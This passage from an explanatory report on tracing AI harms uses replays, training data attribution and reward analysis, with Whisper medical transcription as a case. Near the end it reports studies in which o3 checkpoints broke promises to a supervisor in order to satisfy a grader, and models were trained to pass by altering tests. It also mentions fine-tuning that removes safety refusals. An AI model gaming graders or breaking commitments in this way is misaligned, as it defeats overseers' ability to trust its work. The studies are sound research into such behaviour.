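The difference between 1.0% and 1.2% could easily be chance. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *n* is the number of replays in each configuration, the standard error of the difference is

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*] = √[(0.01 × 0.99 + 0.012 × 0.988)/10,000] ≈ 0.15 points.

The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 0.29 points, so the effect of fine-tuning alone could plausibly be anything from a reduction of 0.09 points to an increase of 0.49. The investigators would need about 43,000 replays per configuration to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.2 points. The interaction is much clearer, at 1.4 points with a margin of about 0.5.

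These margins are valid only if the replays are independent. If the 10,000 replays are 50 visits repeated 200 times each, they provide a lot of information about those 50 visits but much less about the next patient.

### Whether the remaining 1.0% is a defect

The upstream developer may not be responsible for all of the remaining 1.0%, because this rate also depends on the recordings and on what the technology could do at the time. For example, a doctor may have mumbled the name of a drug, or mentioned one that the patient had stopped taking.

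The investigators should therefore run the same recordings through other base models of about the same age, size and price. A model released two years later would be an unfair comparison. If the other models also put false medications in about 1% of notes, the developer can argue that no one was doing better. Similar rates don't fully clear the developer, though, because rivals that share a data supplier may share the flaw. If the other models do so in only 0.2% of notes, something about this model is probably responsible, and the investigators have good reason to look for it in the training data.

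The comparison also has to use the unmodified base model. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) show this in *CARE*, where they fine-tuned a model to replace OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in a customer service system for food delivery. Inspections found failures in 6.42% of the first version's conversations, against 4.60% for GPT-5.4. Someone who saw only these figures might have blamed the base model, but the fine-tuned version also had more confirmed failures than the untuned model it came from. Five more rounds of training cut its rate to 1.97%. The system also separates the model's errors from those caused by faulty tools or instructions, so that engineers don't retrain a model to fix a problem elsewhere.

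### When the answer is "several causes" or "unknown"

Changing one part at a time can miss both causes of a failure when either is enough to produce it. Suppose the word limit and the stock line in the hospital notes were each enough to make the allergy disappear. Removing only one would leave the failure in place, so testers could wrongly conclude that neither was a cause. They would have to remove both to find the problem.

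| Result of the replays | Reasonable verdict |
|---|---|
| The failure remains without the app's prompt and fine-tuning, and comparable base models rarely show it | The base model contributed |
| The failure appears with the fine-tuning and disappears without it, whatever the prompt | Fine-tuning |
| The failure is rare with either change alone and common with both | Several causes, acting together |
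| The failure remains after removing either change and disappears after removing both | Several causes, each sufficient |
| The original system doesn't reproduce the failure, or the margins of error are too wide | Unknown |
| The base model version no longer exists | Unknown as to the base model |

Du and Chen would give each of two sufficient causes a "degree of responsibility" of one half. The formula is

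1 / (|*X*| + |*W*|),

where *X* is the smallest set of actions that would have to change to prevent the harm and *W* is the set that must be held fixed while testing them. Here *X* contains two items and *W* none, which gives 1/2. These degrees aren't shares of the loss and need not add up to one.

Du and Chen's system reports a cause only if a replay confirms it, and it gives a range instead of a single figure when records are missing. On their own benchmark, it assigned no blame for genuine accidents, whereas language models asked to judge the same cases always named someone. An investigator under pressure to find a culprit could make the same mistake. But a finding of "unknown" doesn't mean every company is innocent, especially if one of them deleted the evidence.

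### What passes down the chain

#### Fairness

Hopkins and colleagues tested how far a base model's design limits the companies that fine-tune it. They used small classifiers that sort photographs of birds into land birds and water birds. The backgrounds stood in for a sensitive attribute such as race, because water birds appear more often over water and a classifier can wrongly rely on the background. The researchers trained base models under three definitions of fairness, enforced each with varying strictness, and then fine-tuned those models under the same range of rules. With 20 random starting points, this came to more than 10,000 models.

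Fine-tuning could undo the base model's fairness. But the more strictly the base model had enforced its fairness rule, the more accuracy the fine-tuned model lost in reaching a given level of fairness. The base model's rule affected this trade-off more than the rule used in fine-tuning did. An investigator who checked only whether the original fairness had survived could miss this influence.

The experiment probably overstates the base model's influence on many commercial apps, because the fine-tuning changed only the final layer of the network. A company that retrains every layer can change the model's behavior more.

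#### Safety training

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's trained refusals of dangerous requests, much as it can undo fairness. Hopkins and colleagues cite earlier research in which further training reversed "unlearning", the deliberate removal of knowledge from a model. If a fine-tuned app gives dangerous advice, investigators should put the same request to the unmodified base model. A refusal would suggest that the fine-tuning removed a safeguard. The upstream developer might still have to explain why the safeguard was so fragile, particularly if it sold the fine-tuning service.

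#### System prompts

A system prompt can change a model's behaviour without any training. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) told six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the user's identity, either in the system prompt or in the user's own message. It used 50 descriptions, such as "socialist" or "Christian", and asked each model to write 200 words about each of the 50 groups. Software scored how negative the texts were. For each group, the paper measured the gap between the most and least negative scores across user identities.

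For five of the six models, the average gap was larger when the information about the user was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. The difference was 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.127 for GPT-4o, but practically zero for GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists perpetuate inequality when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but described them neutrally when the user's message contained the same information. In a second test, the models ranked people for resources such as organ transplants. Putting the information in the system prompt usually moved the rankings further from those given without any information about the user.

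One weakness is that the system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message only stated the identity. Some of the effect may come from that extra instruction rather than from where the identity was placed. Either way, an app maker could introduce a bias through a system prompt that users can't see, and the size of the bias would depend on the base model it chose.

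### OpenAI's Whisper in medical transcription

OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model that anyone can download, in 2022. It transcribes speech well but sometimes writes sentences that nobody said. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) summarises the best-known measurement of this problem, by Koenecke and colleagues in 2024. They used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence or implied false authority. Whisper invented text more often for speakers with longer pauses, a symptom of aphasia.

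The problem became widely known that October through an Associated Press investigation that included interviews with more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers (Language Log, *Psychotic Whisper*). In one transcript, Whisper invented a medication called "hyperactivated antibiotics" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI had advised against using the model in "decision-making contexts" where errors could have serious consequences, but more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had begun to use a tool that the company Nabla had built on Whisper. KSL's *AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things no one said* names Children's Hospital Los Angeles among them. Nabla had fine-tuned its tool on medical language, so the 1% rate may not apply to it.

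#### Suspected causes

Developers told the Associated Press that Whisper's invented text tended to appear during pauses, background noise or music. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, tested this by feeding Whisper sounds without speech, and found that certain phrases recurred. Zolkepli's explanation is that the part of Whisper that writes the text is a language model trained to produce fluent sentences, so when the audio provides little information, it tends to write a likely sentence instead of stopping.

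The measured rate depends heavily on the recordings and on what counts as an invention. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Barański and colleagues found text in 40.3% of clips without speech when they tested Whisper large-v3. Zolkepli tested the same version and found words in 89.9% of clips of non-speech sounds and 61.9% of clips of quiet rooms. None of these figures predicts how often a clinic's notes will contain an invented drug, because most of a medical visit is speech. To estimate that, an expert would need recordings of real visits, including the pauses.

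#### Comparing Whisper with its descendants

Zolkepli also ran the same clips through OpenAI's models and fine-tuned versions of them, which is close to a counterfactual replay. One comparison was between Whisper turbo and a version that the company Mesolitica had fine-tuned for Malay. Mesolitica had included audio without speech in its training data to reduce invented text.

| Test | Whisper turbo | Fine-tuned version |
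|---|---|---|
| Wrote words over a quiet room | 59.5% | 16.7% |
| Wrote words over other non-speech sounds | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Word error rate, clear English speech | 3.5% | 10.6% |
| Word error rate, Malaysian speech | 31.8% | 60.7% |

The base model had the weakness before fine-tuning, which greatly reduced it. But fine-tuning also made the model much less accurate on real speech, and it produced no text for 58% of clips that contained repeated words. A medical app with the same trade-off might invent fewer drug names but omit more allergies. The base model's developer would then be a plausible source of the invented names, and the app maker a plausible source of the omissions.

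Zolkepli argues that Whisper's weakness also passes to models trained on its transcripts, because their developers filter out the invented text and leave no training examples where the correct output is no text. That is plausible, but Zolkepli didn't test those models. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cites a finding that one of them, Distil-Whisper, is less prone than Whisper to inventing text on long recordings.

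Other developers' speech recognition models also invent text when a recording contains only noise. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested four, including one that had been fine-tuned, and found that they wrote text for 25% to 35% of noise-only files. These rates can't be compared with Whisper's because the recordings were different. They do suggest that the weakness is common in speech recognition, which would make it harder to call Whisper defective for that reason.

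#### Later developments

Researchers have since found several ways to reduce the problem. *Calm-Whisper* reports cutting invented text on non-speech audio by over 80% without losing accuracy on speech. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, adjusted the model's internal signals while it ran. This reduced large-v3's rate of invented text from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy. Zolkepli trained models on a mix of silent clips and clips in which someone actually says the commonly invented phrases. The best model transcribed words in 2.4% of quiet-room clips, down from 61.9%, and also recognised more of the phrases when people spoke them.

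These repairs show that the weakness can be avoided in speech recognition. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI was careless in 2022, since they all came years later. They are more useful for judging what OpenAI and app makers could do now.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reported in August that the patient organisation Healthwatch England had found AI medical transcription tools getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. Twenty-seven of these tools were in use, and none was regulated as a medical device. According to Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, a study of two AI scribes by Lukac and colleagues found some improvement in measures of doctors' burnout but also clinically significant inaccuracies. To link any of these errors to Whisper, an investigator would have to find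 out which speech model the product used and then replay the original audio, which is impossible if the app maker has deleted the recordings to protect patients' privacy.

### Whom people blame

Judges and jurors may not assign blame as replay would suggest. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked 160 people in the UK and US about an imaginary AI system that hacked bank accounts. One part of the system, a language model, planned the theft, and the other, an "agentic tool", carried it out. Half of the participants read that the user had ordered the hacking, and the other half that the user had only asked for money and the AI had chosen the method. Participants rated each party separately from 0 to 100.

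| When the AI chose to hack | Caused the harm | To blame |
|---|---|---|
| User | 25 | 28 |
| Language model | 69 | 70 |
| Agentic tool | 78 | 79 |

Participants blamed the tool significantly more than the language model that directed it. Yet when they were asked how likely the theft would have been without each part, which is what a replay is meant to estimate, their answers for the two didn't differ significantly. Carro and Lagnado suggest that the tool attracted more blame because it was closer to the harm. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants mostly blamed the user and rated the two AI parts similarly.

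This could matter for a base model's developer, whose contribution is usually further from the injury than the app maker's. A jury might understand that the patient would have been safe if either company had avoided its mistake and still blame the app maker more. But in another of Carro and Lagnado's experiments, where a developer had either ignored its safety tests or never run them, participants saw it as a major cause in both versions despite its distance from the injury. That experiment had only one developer, so it doesn't show how people would divide blame between the company that trained a model and the company that built an app on it.

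The way an expert describes the system may also influence the result. Participants who read about a single AI that had chosen to hack gave the user an average causal rating of 51. When the description split the same AI into two parts, the user's average rating was 25, although the user's actions were the same. These ratings came from separate groups, but the difference is large enough that lawyers should care whether an expert presents an app as one product or as a chain of components.

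## Tracing a behaviour to training data

Counterfactual replay might show that fine-tuning on the hospital notes made the penicillin app leave out allergies. But it treats the notes as one block, so the app maker still wouldn't know what in them caused the problem. The obvious candidate is the stock line about no known allergies at the end of nearly every note. Training data attribution can test this by estimating how much particular training examples contributed to a model's output.

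### Retraining without the suspect data

The most convincing test is to retrain the model without the suspect data, keep everything else the same, and see whether the behaviour remains. The app maker would fine-tune the base model once on the full notes and once on the same notes with the stock line removed. It would then run recorded visits through both models and compare how often each omits an allergy.

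If the test removes whole notes, the app maker should also train a model with the same number of randomly chosen notes removed, because training on less data can make a model worse, whatever was removed. The app maker should repeat each run with different random seeds, since two models trained on identical data can still behave differently.

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on a model with 152 million parameters that was learning arithmetic from web text and four kinds of synthetic example. The researchers deleted one kind at a time from a stretch of the training, with three random seeds for each deletion. After random deletions of the same size, the model solved an average of 148 out of 200 test problems. Without worked examples it solved none. Without simple facts such as "88 * 2 = 176" it solved 126, and without examples written as computer code it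 solved 139, close to the random result. The worked examples shared the format of the test problems, so the model may have needed them partly to learn that format.

An app maker can usually repeat its fine-tuning without the suspect data and compare the results. At the token counts in the earlier example of the EU's threshold, training the base model once would take as much computing power as about 75,000 fine-tuning runs. For the base model, even one comparison requires another full training run, and repeating it with different random seeds requires several. Checking every document separately would take one run per document, and a large model may learn from billions of them. Investigators therefore need a less compute-intensive way to estimate what retraining would show, if only to decide which data to suspect.

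### Influence functions

An influence function estimates, without retraining, how removing a training example would change a model. If the "model" is the mean of 2, 4, 6 and 20, its value is 8. The retraining test removes 20 and recalculates the mean, which falls by exactly 4, to 4.

The influence estimate starts from a smaller change. It measures how fast the mean moves when the number 20 begins to count for slightly less, and assumes that the speed stays constant until 20 counts for nothing. If *w* is the weight given to 20, the mean is

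(12 + 20*w*) / (3 + *w*).

The slope of this formula at *w* = 1 is 3, so we estimate that removing 20 lowers the mean by 3. The actual drop is larger because the slope gets steeper as *w* shrinks. The same calculation works for the other numbers.

| Number removed | Actual change in the mean | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2.00 | +1.50 |
| 4 | +1.33 | +1.00 |
| 6 | +0.67 | +0.50 |
| 20 | −4.00 | −3.00 |

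Every estimate is a quarter too small, but the estimates are in the right order. With a million numbers instead of four, the error from removing one would be negligible. Removing a large group would still cause a large error. If a fifth of the numbers were removed, the estimate would be a fifth too small.

For a neural network, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

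*I*(*z*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

The symbols mean the following:

- *z* is a training example, such as one hospital note.
- *q* is the output under investigation, such as the words "no known allergies" in the patient's summary.
- *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a piece of text. It is low for text that the model considers likely.
- ∇*L*(*z*) and ∇*L*(*q*) are gradients. A gradient is a list with one entry for each of the model's weights, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes.
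- *H* is the Hessian, a table that describes how the average training loss curves when the weights change. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, converts the pull of one example into the distance the weights would move.
- ᵀ means that one multiplies the two resulting lists entry by entry and adds up the products.

All of these use the model's weights at the end of training. Dividing *I* by the number of training examples estimates how much the loss on *q* would have risen if the developer had left out *z*. A positive score therefore means the example made the output more likely. In the toy case, the only weight is the mean, and the loss is half the squared distance from it. The gradient for 20 is 8 − 20 = −12, the Hessian is 1, and −12 / 4 gives the same −3.

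#### Shortcuts for large models

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, so a model with a billion weights would need a table of 10¹⁸ entries, which is too large to store or invert. Most methods therefore treat each layer separately. One of them, K-FAC, also builds each layer's table from two much smaller ones. The crudest method ignores the curvature and only checks how similar the two gradients are.

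The formula also assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, where any small change in the weights would make the model worse. Developers rarely train neural networks for that long. The usual fix is to add a constant to the Hessian so that the calculation works, but Sindlinger and colleagues cite research showing that such fixes change what the formula estimates, which may then no longer be the effect of leaving out the example.

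### Projected gradients

Storing a full gradient for every training example is also impractical. TRAK, the method that Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) introduced, shortens the gradients by multiplying each one by a random table of numbers. This sounds destructive, but it roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are. TRAK works in five steps:

1. Treat the model's output as if it changed in a straight line with the weights.
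2. Shorten the gradients by random projection.
3. Score each training example with a standard formula from regression.
4. Average the results over several models trained on random parts of the data.
5. Set the smallest scores to zero.

To trace a behaviour with TRAK, an investigator needs the weights, the training data and preferably several trained models, although saved versions from one training run can be used instead. Most of the computation goes into calculating a gradient for every training example. Park and colleagues found TRAK about as accurate as a method that trains thousands of models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. A later theoretical analysis, *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), concludes that TRAK's linear approximation introduces substantial error but can still distinguish highly influential examples from unimportant ones. Compressing the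 gradients too much can destroy this distinction.

The stored gradients still take up a lot of space. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses them further and applies the method to Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model. For 3.8 million training examples, the gradients took up about 1.4 terabytes, and scoring 1,000 outputs took 14 minutes. However, these were fine-tuning examples, and the method remains untested on the much larger body of text used in a model's original training. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) traces losses of safety to training data using a simplified version that leaves out the curvature correction, because it only needs to rank documents.

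### Text matching

Text matching doesn't need the model. OLMoTrace, a tool that Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, looks for word sequences in a model's answer that appear verbatim in the model's training data. It keeps the longest and rarest matches and ranks the documents containing them by relevance to the whole conversation. The training data for OLMo-2-32B contain 4.6 trillion tokens, but a search takes about 4.5 seconds on average because the tool sorts the text in advance. It runs on one server with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage.

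OLMoTrace is cheap to run and easy to explain to a judge, but Liu and colleagues warn that users shouldn't assume the documents it finds caused the answer. It also misses anything the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that when the variables in code had been renamed, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source of longer passages.

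In the penicillin case, a search could quickly find every hospital note that contains "no known allergies". If the summary had just left out the allergy, there would be no phrase to search for.

### Scoring the estimates against retraining

Park and colleagues also proposed the usual measure of accuracy, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). It works like this:

1. Remove a random part of the training data, retrain, and record the new model's loss on the output in question.
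2. Repeat this with many different random parts.
3. For each part, add up the attribution scores of the examples that remain to get a predicted result.
4. Rank the predictions and the actual results, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

A score of 1 means the two orders agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no better than chance. In the toy case, the influence estimates would score 1 even though each is a quarter too small. The LDS tests whether a method gets the order right, but it is a poor test of whether the method gets the size of an effect right.

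Computing the score requires training many models. Park and colleagues trained 500 for one experiment, five on each of 100 subsets. For the largest models, Li and colleagues used a substitute, the tail-patch score. They trained the model for one more step on the examples that the method ranked highest and measured how much more likely the output became. This tests cause and effect, but over one extra step instead of a whole training run.

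The most accurate method is MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025). It works backward through the recorded training run and calculates exactly how the output would respond to a tiny change in each example's weight. In the toy case, this is the slope of 3. Other methods can only approximate this value for a neural network. Tracing each output with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that takes less computation to trace many outputs at once but loses some accuracy, and tests it on a language model with 92 million parameters.

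| Source | Model | Data traced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, about 2 billion parameters | Fine-tuning data | LDS of 0.97 for MAGIC with 1% of the data removed; TRAK and EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, no better than chance |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 124 million | Wikipedia text | LDS of 0.34 for LoRIF in seconds to minutes; 0.39 for EK-FAC in 20 hours |
| Li and colleagues | Apertus, 70 billion | Fine-tuning data | Tail-patch score of 0.39%, against 0.18% for an earlier method; no LDS |
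| Lee and colleagues | 86 million | A full training run | LDS of 0.17 to 0.22 for MAGIC |
| Lee and colleagues | 152 million | Stretches of 100 training steps | LDS of 0.86 to 0.99 for MAGIC |

The impressive score of 0.97 comes from fine-tuning. When Lee and colleagues applied MAGIC to a model's whole training from scratch, the numbers in the calculation grew until almost 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Limiting this growth gave every example an ordinary-looking score, but those scores predicted the results of retraining little better than chance. If an expert presented a list of such scores in court, nobody could tell from the list alone that it was nearly worthless.

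#### What the top-ranked examples contain

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the highest-ranked examples are the ones an investigator is looking for. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without any sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. This let them confirm that the model had learned the pattern or fact from those sentences. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained it. The best figure was 30% for another pattern and 35% for facts.

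Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, the list might include sentences that mentioned only Paris. Some results were less helpful, such as the fragment "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked highly because the method gives extra weight to a name in a very short text. The problem persists in larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an earlier study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in which documents supporting a fact reached the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

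### Repeated and look-alike text

The stock line is a difficult case for attribution because it appears in so many notes. If 95,000 notes end with it, removing any one changes almost nothing, so each may get a tiny score even if together they caused the omission.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well attribution methods work when many training documents teach the same fact. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on invented facts so that they knew which documents had taught it each one. With one document per fact, the attribution method TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that looked like the test question reduced TRAK's result almost to zero. A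 simple keyword search did well throughout because the invented names were easy to match.

The standard loss is part of the problem. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct next word, the gradient of the standard loss is (1 − *p*) times the gradient of an alternative measure, the negative log-odds. When *p* is 0.99, the standard gradient is only a hundredth as large as the alternative. A model trained on thousands of examples of "no known allergies" will give those words a very high probability, so the method gives very little weight to the phrase being investigated.

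Yu and colleagues switched to the alternative measure and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. Across six methods, this raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. They also removed the top-ranked documents from a separate collection of facts and retrained the model. Removing the documents that TRAK picked out with the new measure lowered the model's accuracy by 40%, compared with 8% with the old one. Such large gains from simple changes suggest that a negative result from an older version of these methods deserves little trust.

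Retraining can also miss a cause if the model could have learned the same thing from other data. In the experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues, a model trained on Wikipedia had learned about 660 of the facts they tested. They removed the sentences that linked the two names in each fact, along with many that mentioned only one, but the retrained model lost only 261 of those facts. Their filters probably missed some sentences, and the model may have predicted other answers from related facts. If the upstream developer's web data also contained thousands of medical notes with the stock line, removing the line from the hospitals' notes and retraining might not bring the allergy back.

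### Traits in data that looks unrelated

All of this depends on an investigator recognising the harmful data on seeing it, which is not always possible. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model trained on text written by another model sometimes takes on that model's traits, even though the text never mentions them and appears to be about something else. They named this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes one model that picked up a fondness for cats this way. It also reports that researchers have found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in smaller open models.

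The cause is disputed. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, the effect may be rarer in models whose developers train all the weights. But many app makers use LoRA because it saves them a lot of money.

Training data generated by one model can pass a content screen and still change the behaviour of another model trained on it, because a screen can only catch what is visible in the text. Text matching would fail for the same reason. The EU's public training summary may be a better lead, since it should name the model that generated the data if that is a general-purpose model on the market. An investigator could then test whether both models show the behaviour.

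Fault is also hard to judge, because an app maker that screened its data carefully and found nothing wrong has a good argument that it acted reasonably, even though the data may have caused the behaviour.

### What the evidence can support

Ko (2026), in *From Concepts to Actual Causes*, distinguishes general causal claims about how a system tends to behave from singular causal claims about a particular incident. Ko writes about the internal parts of robot models, but the distinction also applies to data. For example, "Notes with a stock line about allergies tend to make models omit allergies" is a general claim, while "The stock line caused the omission of this patient's allergy" is a singular one.

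Retraining is good at supporting the general claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the app maker fine-tunes five models with the stock line and five without it, and the rate of omissions falls from 3% to 1%. If cutting the line caused no new omissions, the share of the original omissions that it prevented is

(3 − 1) / 3 = 2/3.

About 67% of omissions would then be due to the line. To learn more about the patient's own case, investigators should replay her recorded visit through all ten models. If the models with the line dropped her allergy in 90% of the replays and the others in 2%, the claim that the line caused the omission in her case would be strong too. That claim would be much weaker if both groups dropped it half the time, whatever the average over other patients.

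Tracing a behaviour to a single document is far harder than tracing it to a kind of data. Lee and colleagues ranked individual blocks of text by influence, then repeated the training with another random seed, batch size or optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights). The new rankings were practically unrelated to the old ones, with correlations no higher than 0.09, although the patterns for whole kinds of data recurred. An opposing expert could therefore reproduce the finding that worked examples mattered, but would probably get a different list of the most influential blocks.

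A highly ranked document may not have pushed the model in the suspected direction. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts appeared at more than twice their expected rate among the most helpful 5% of blocks, and just as often among the most harmful 5%.

The instability doesn't make MAGIC's rankings wrong. Ilyas and Engstrom explain that MAGIC estimates how one specific model would have behaved with different data, while most methods estimate how newly trained models would behave on average. A patient injured by a model cares about how that particular model would have behaved. But MAGIC's estimate depends on the starting weights and the exact order of the data, so its accuracy is limited by the accuracy of the training record.

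An expert who relies on attribution scores should therefore show that the scores predict the results of retraining for the model in question, or at least for a smaller one trained in the same way. Yu and colleagues urge caution in high-stakes uses, and Sindlinger and colleagues warn that a mistaken trace could lead to "unwarranted blame". It is safest to use the scores to identify suspect data and then retrain the model without it. Retraining is realistic for the hospital notes but usually not for a large base model, so a court may have to settle for scores that nobody has checked at that scale.

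### Who can run the tests

Dehghantanha and Homayoun reserve training data attribution for investigators with full access, but the requirements vary by test. An app maker can do more with its own fine-tuning data than with the data used to train the shared model.

| Test | What it requires | Who can run it on the base model's data | Who can run it on the hospital notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Data, training settings and computing power | Upstream developer | App maker, even if it used the developer's fine-tuning service |
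| Influence functions and TRAK | Data and weights | Upstream developer | App maker, if it holds the weights |
| MAGIC | Data, weights and a record that allows an exact rerun | Upstream developer, in principle | App maker, if it ran the training itself |
| Text matching | Data | Upstream developer, or anyone if the data are public | App maker |

The patient's expert cannot run any of these tests without help. A court could order the upstream developer to let a neutral expert search the training data and report only the matches. Complying with an order to retrain a large model would cost far more than the damages for most injuries.

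The expert could also experiment on an open model whose training data are public, such as OLMo. If adding notes with the stock line to its training data made that model omit allergies, this would support the general claim that such notes can cause the omission. The developer could fairly reply that its model is larger and was trained on different text. Only someone with access to the developer's model could test whether those differences matter.

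## Tracing a behaviour to training and release decisions

A harmful behaviour can come from how a model was trained to answer, even if no particular document caused it. In the penicillin case, the upstream developer may have used good medical text and then trained the model to give short answers because users liked them. It would have done this through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers, a grader (usually a program) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each score that counts towards the total is a reward signal. People at the company choose these signals, decide how much each one counts, and later decide whether the model is good enough to release.

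Experiments can show how a reward signal affected the model, but an investigator also has to read the test results and approvals in date order to learn what people knew on the day of the release.

### Changing one reward at a time

The easiest experiment is to compare saved checkpoints from one training run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investigator runs the same recorded visits through four checkpoints and finds that allergies are missing from 1.0%, 1.1%, 2.9% and 3.0% of summaries, from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The change log shows that the developer added a reward for brevity just after saving the second checkpoint. The reward may well have caused the increase, but the developer may have changed other things in the same week.

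To test the suspicion, the developer would resume training from the 1.1% checkpoint twice, once with the brevity reward and once without it. If omissions reach 3.0% with the reward and only 1.2% without it, the reward accounts for 1.8 percentage points. A developer that has already dropped the reward can put it back and see whether the omissions return. Either way, it should repeat the runs with different random seeds. These runs take less computing power than training from scratch, but they are possible only if the developer kept the checkpoint and the old training code.

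OpenAI did part of this work for a harmless habit when it explained, in *Where the goblins came from* (2026), why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many of these mentions as other responses. OpenAI then compared answers with and without creatures that the model had written to the same task during training. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creatures higher.

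The habit also appeared in responses to users who never chose the personality. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses generated without the Nerdy instructions as in those generated with them. An app maker could in this way inherit a fault from a reward the upstream developer meant for a different product.

The same-task comparison is good evidence that the reward favoured creatures. The evidence that this reward caused the wider spread is weaker, because it is mainly that two rates rose together. OpenAI later removed the reward and also filtered creature words out of the training data, so the fix doesn't separate the effects of the reward and the data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the source, and it also had the habit.

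### What changed during o3's training

The most careful published comparison of checkpoints concerns a subtler problem called reward-seeking, in which a model may learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing what its developer intended. Nobody can tell the difference as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

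The researchers fine-tuned pairs of copies of each checkpoint on invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Stating both preferences matters because in early trials, models that had learned only one party's preference often inferred that everyone else shared it.

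Højmark and colleagues then gave both copies a test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its programming task only by breaking the promise. They ran the test about 300 times on each copy of an early checkpoint and each copy of a late one.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
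|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column applies the measure that the study uses for its other tests. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, the gap is

ln[*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] − ln[*p*₂ / (1 − *p*₂)].

A plain difference in percentages would understate changes near 0% or 100%, where a rate has little room to move.

The study also tested the method on matters of taste, such as whether code uses single or double quotation marks. It set four parties against one another in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law. This required 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints favoured the grader's preference more, while the balance among the other three parties changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints simply respond more to whatever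 they have read.

The evidence comes from one training run, and the checkpoints had no safety training, so the percentages may not hold for the o3 that OpenAI released. The tasks were mostly short. In two of the four main coding tests, the increase was smaller and sometimes uncertain. Fine-tuning on the invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways.

A larger gap for someone trying to establish responsibility is that the comparison doesn't identify a decision. It shows that the tendency grew during reinforcement learning, but not which reward or exercise made it grow. Another of the study's experiments comes closer, using two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks the models could pass by altering the tests. After that training, the average shift towards the grader's taste rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model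 and from 2 to 15 in the other. Rewarding successful cheating therefore seems to have increased reward-seeking in both.

### OpenAI's inquiry into GPT-4o

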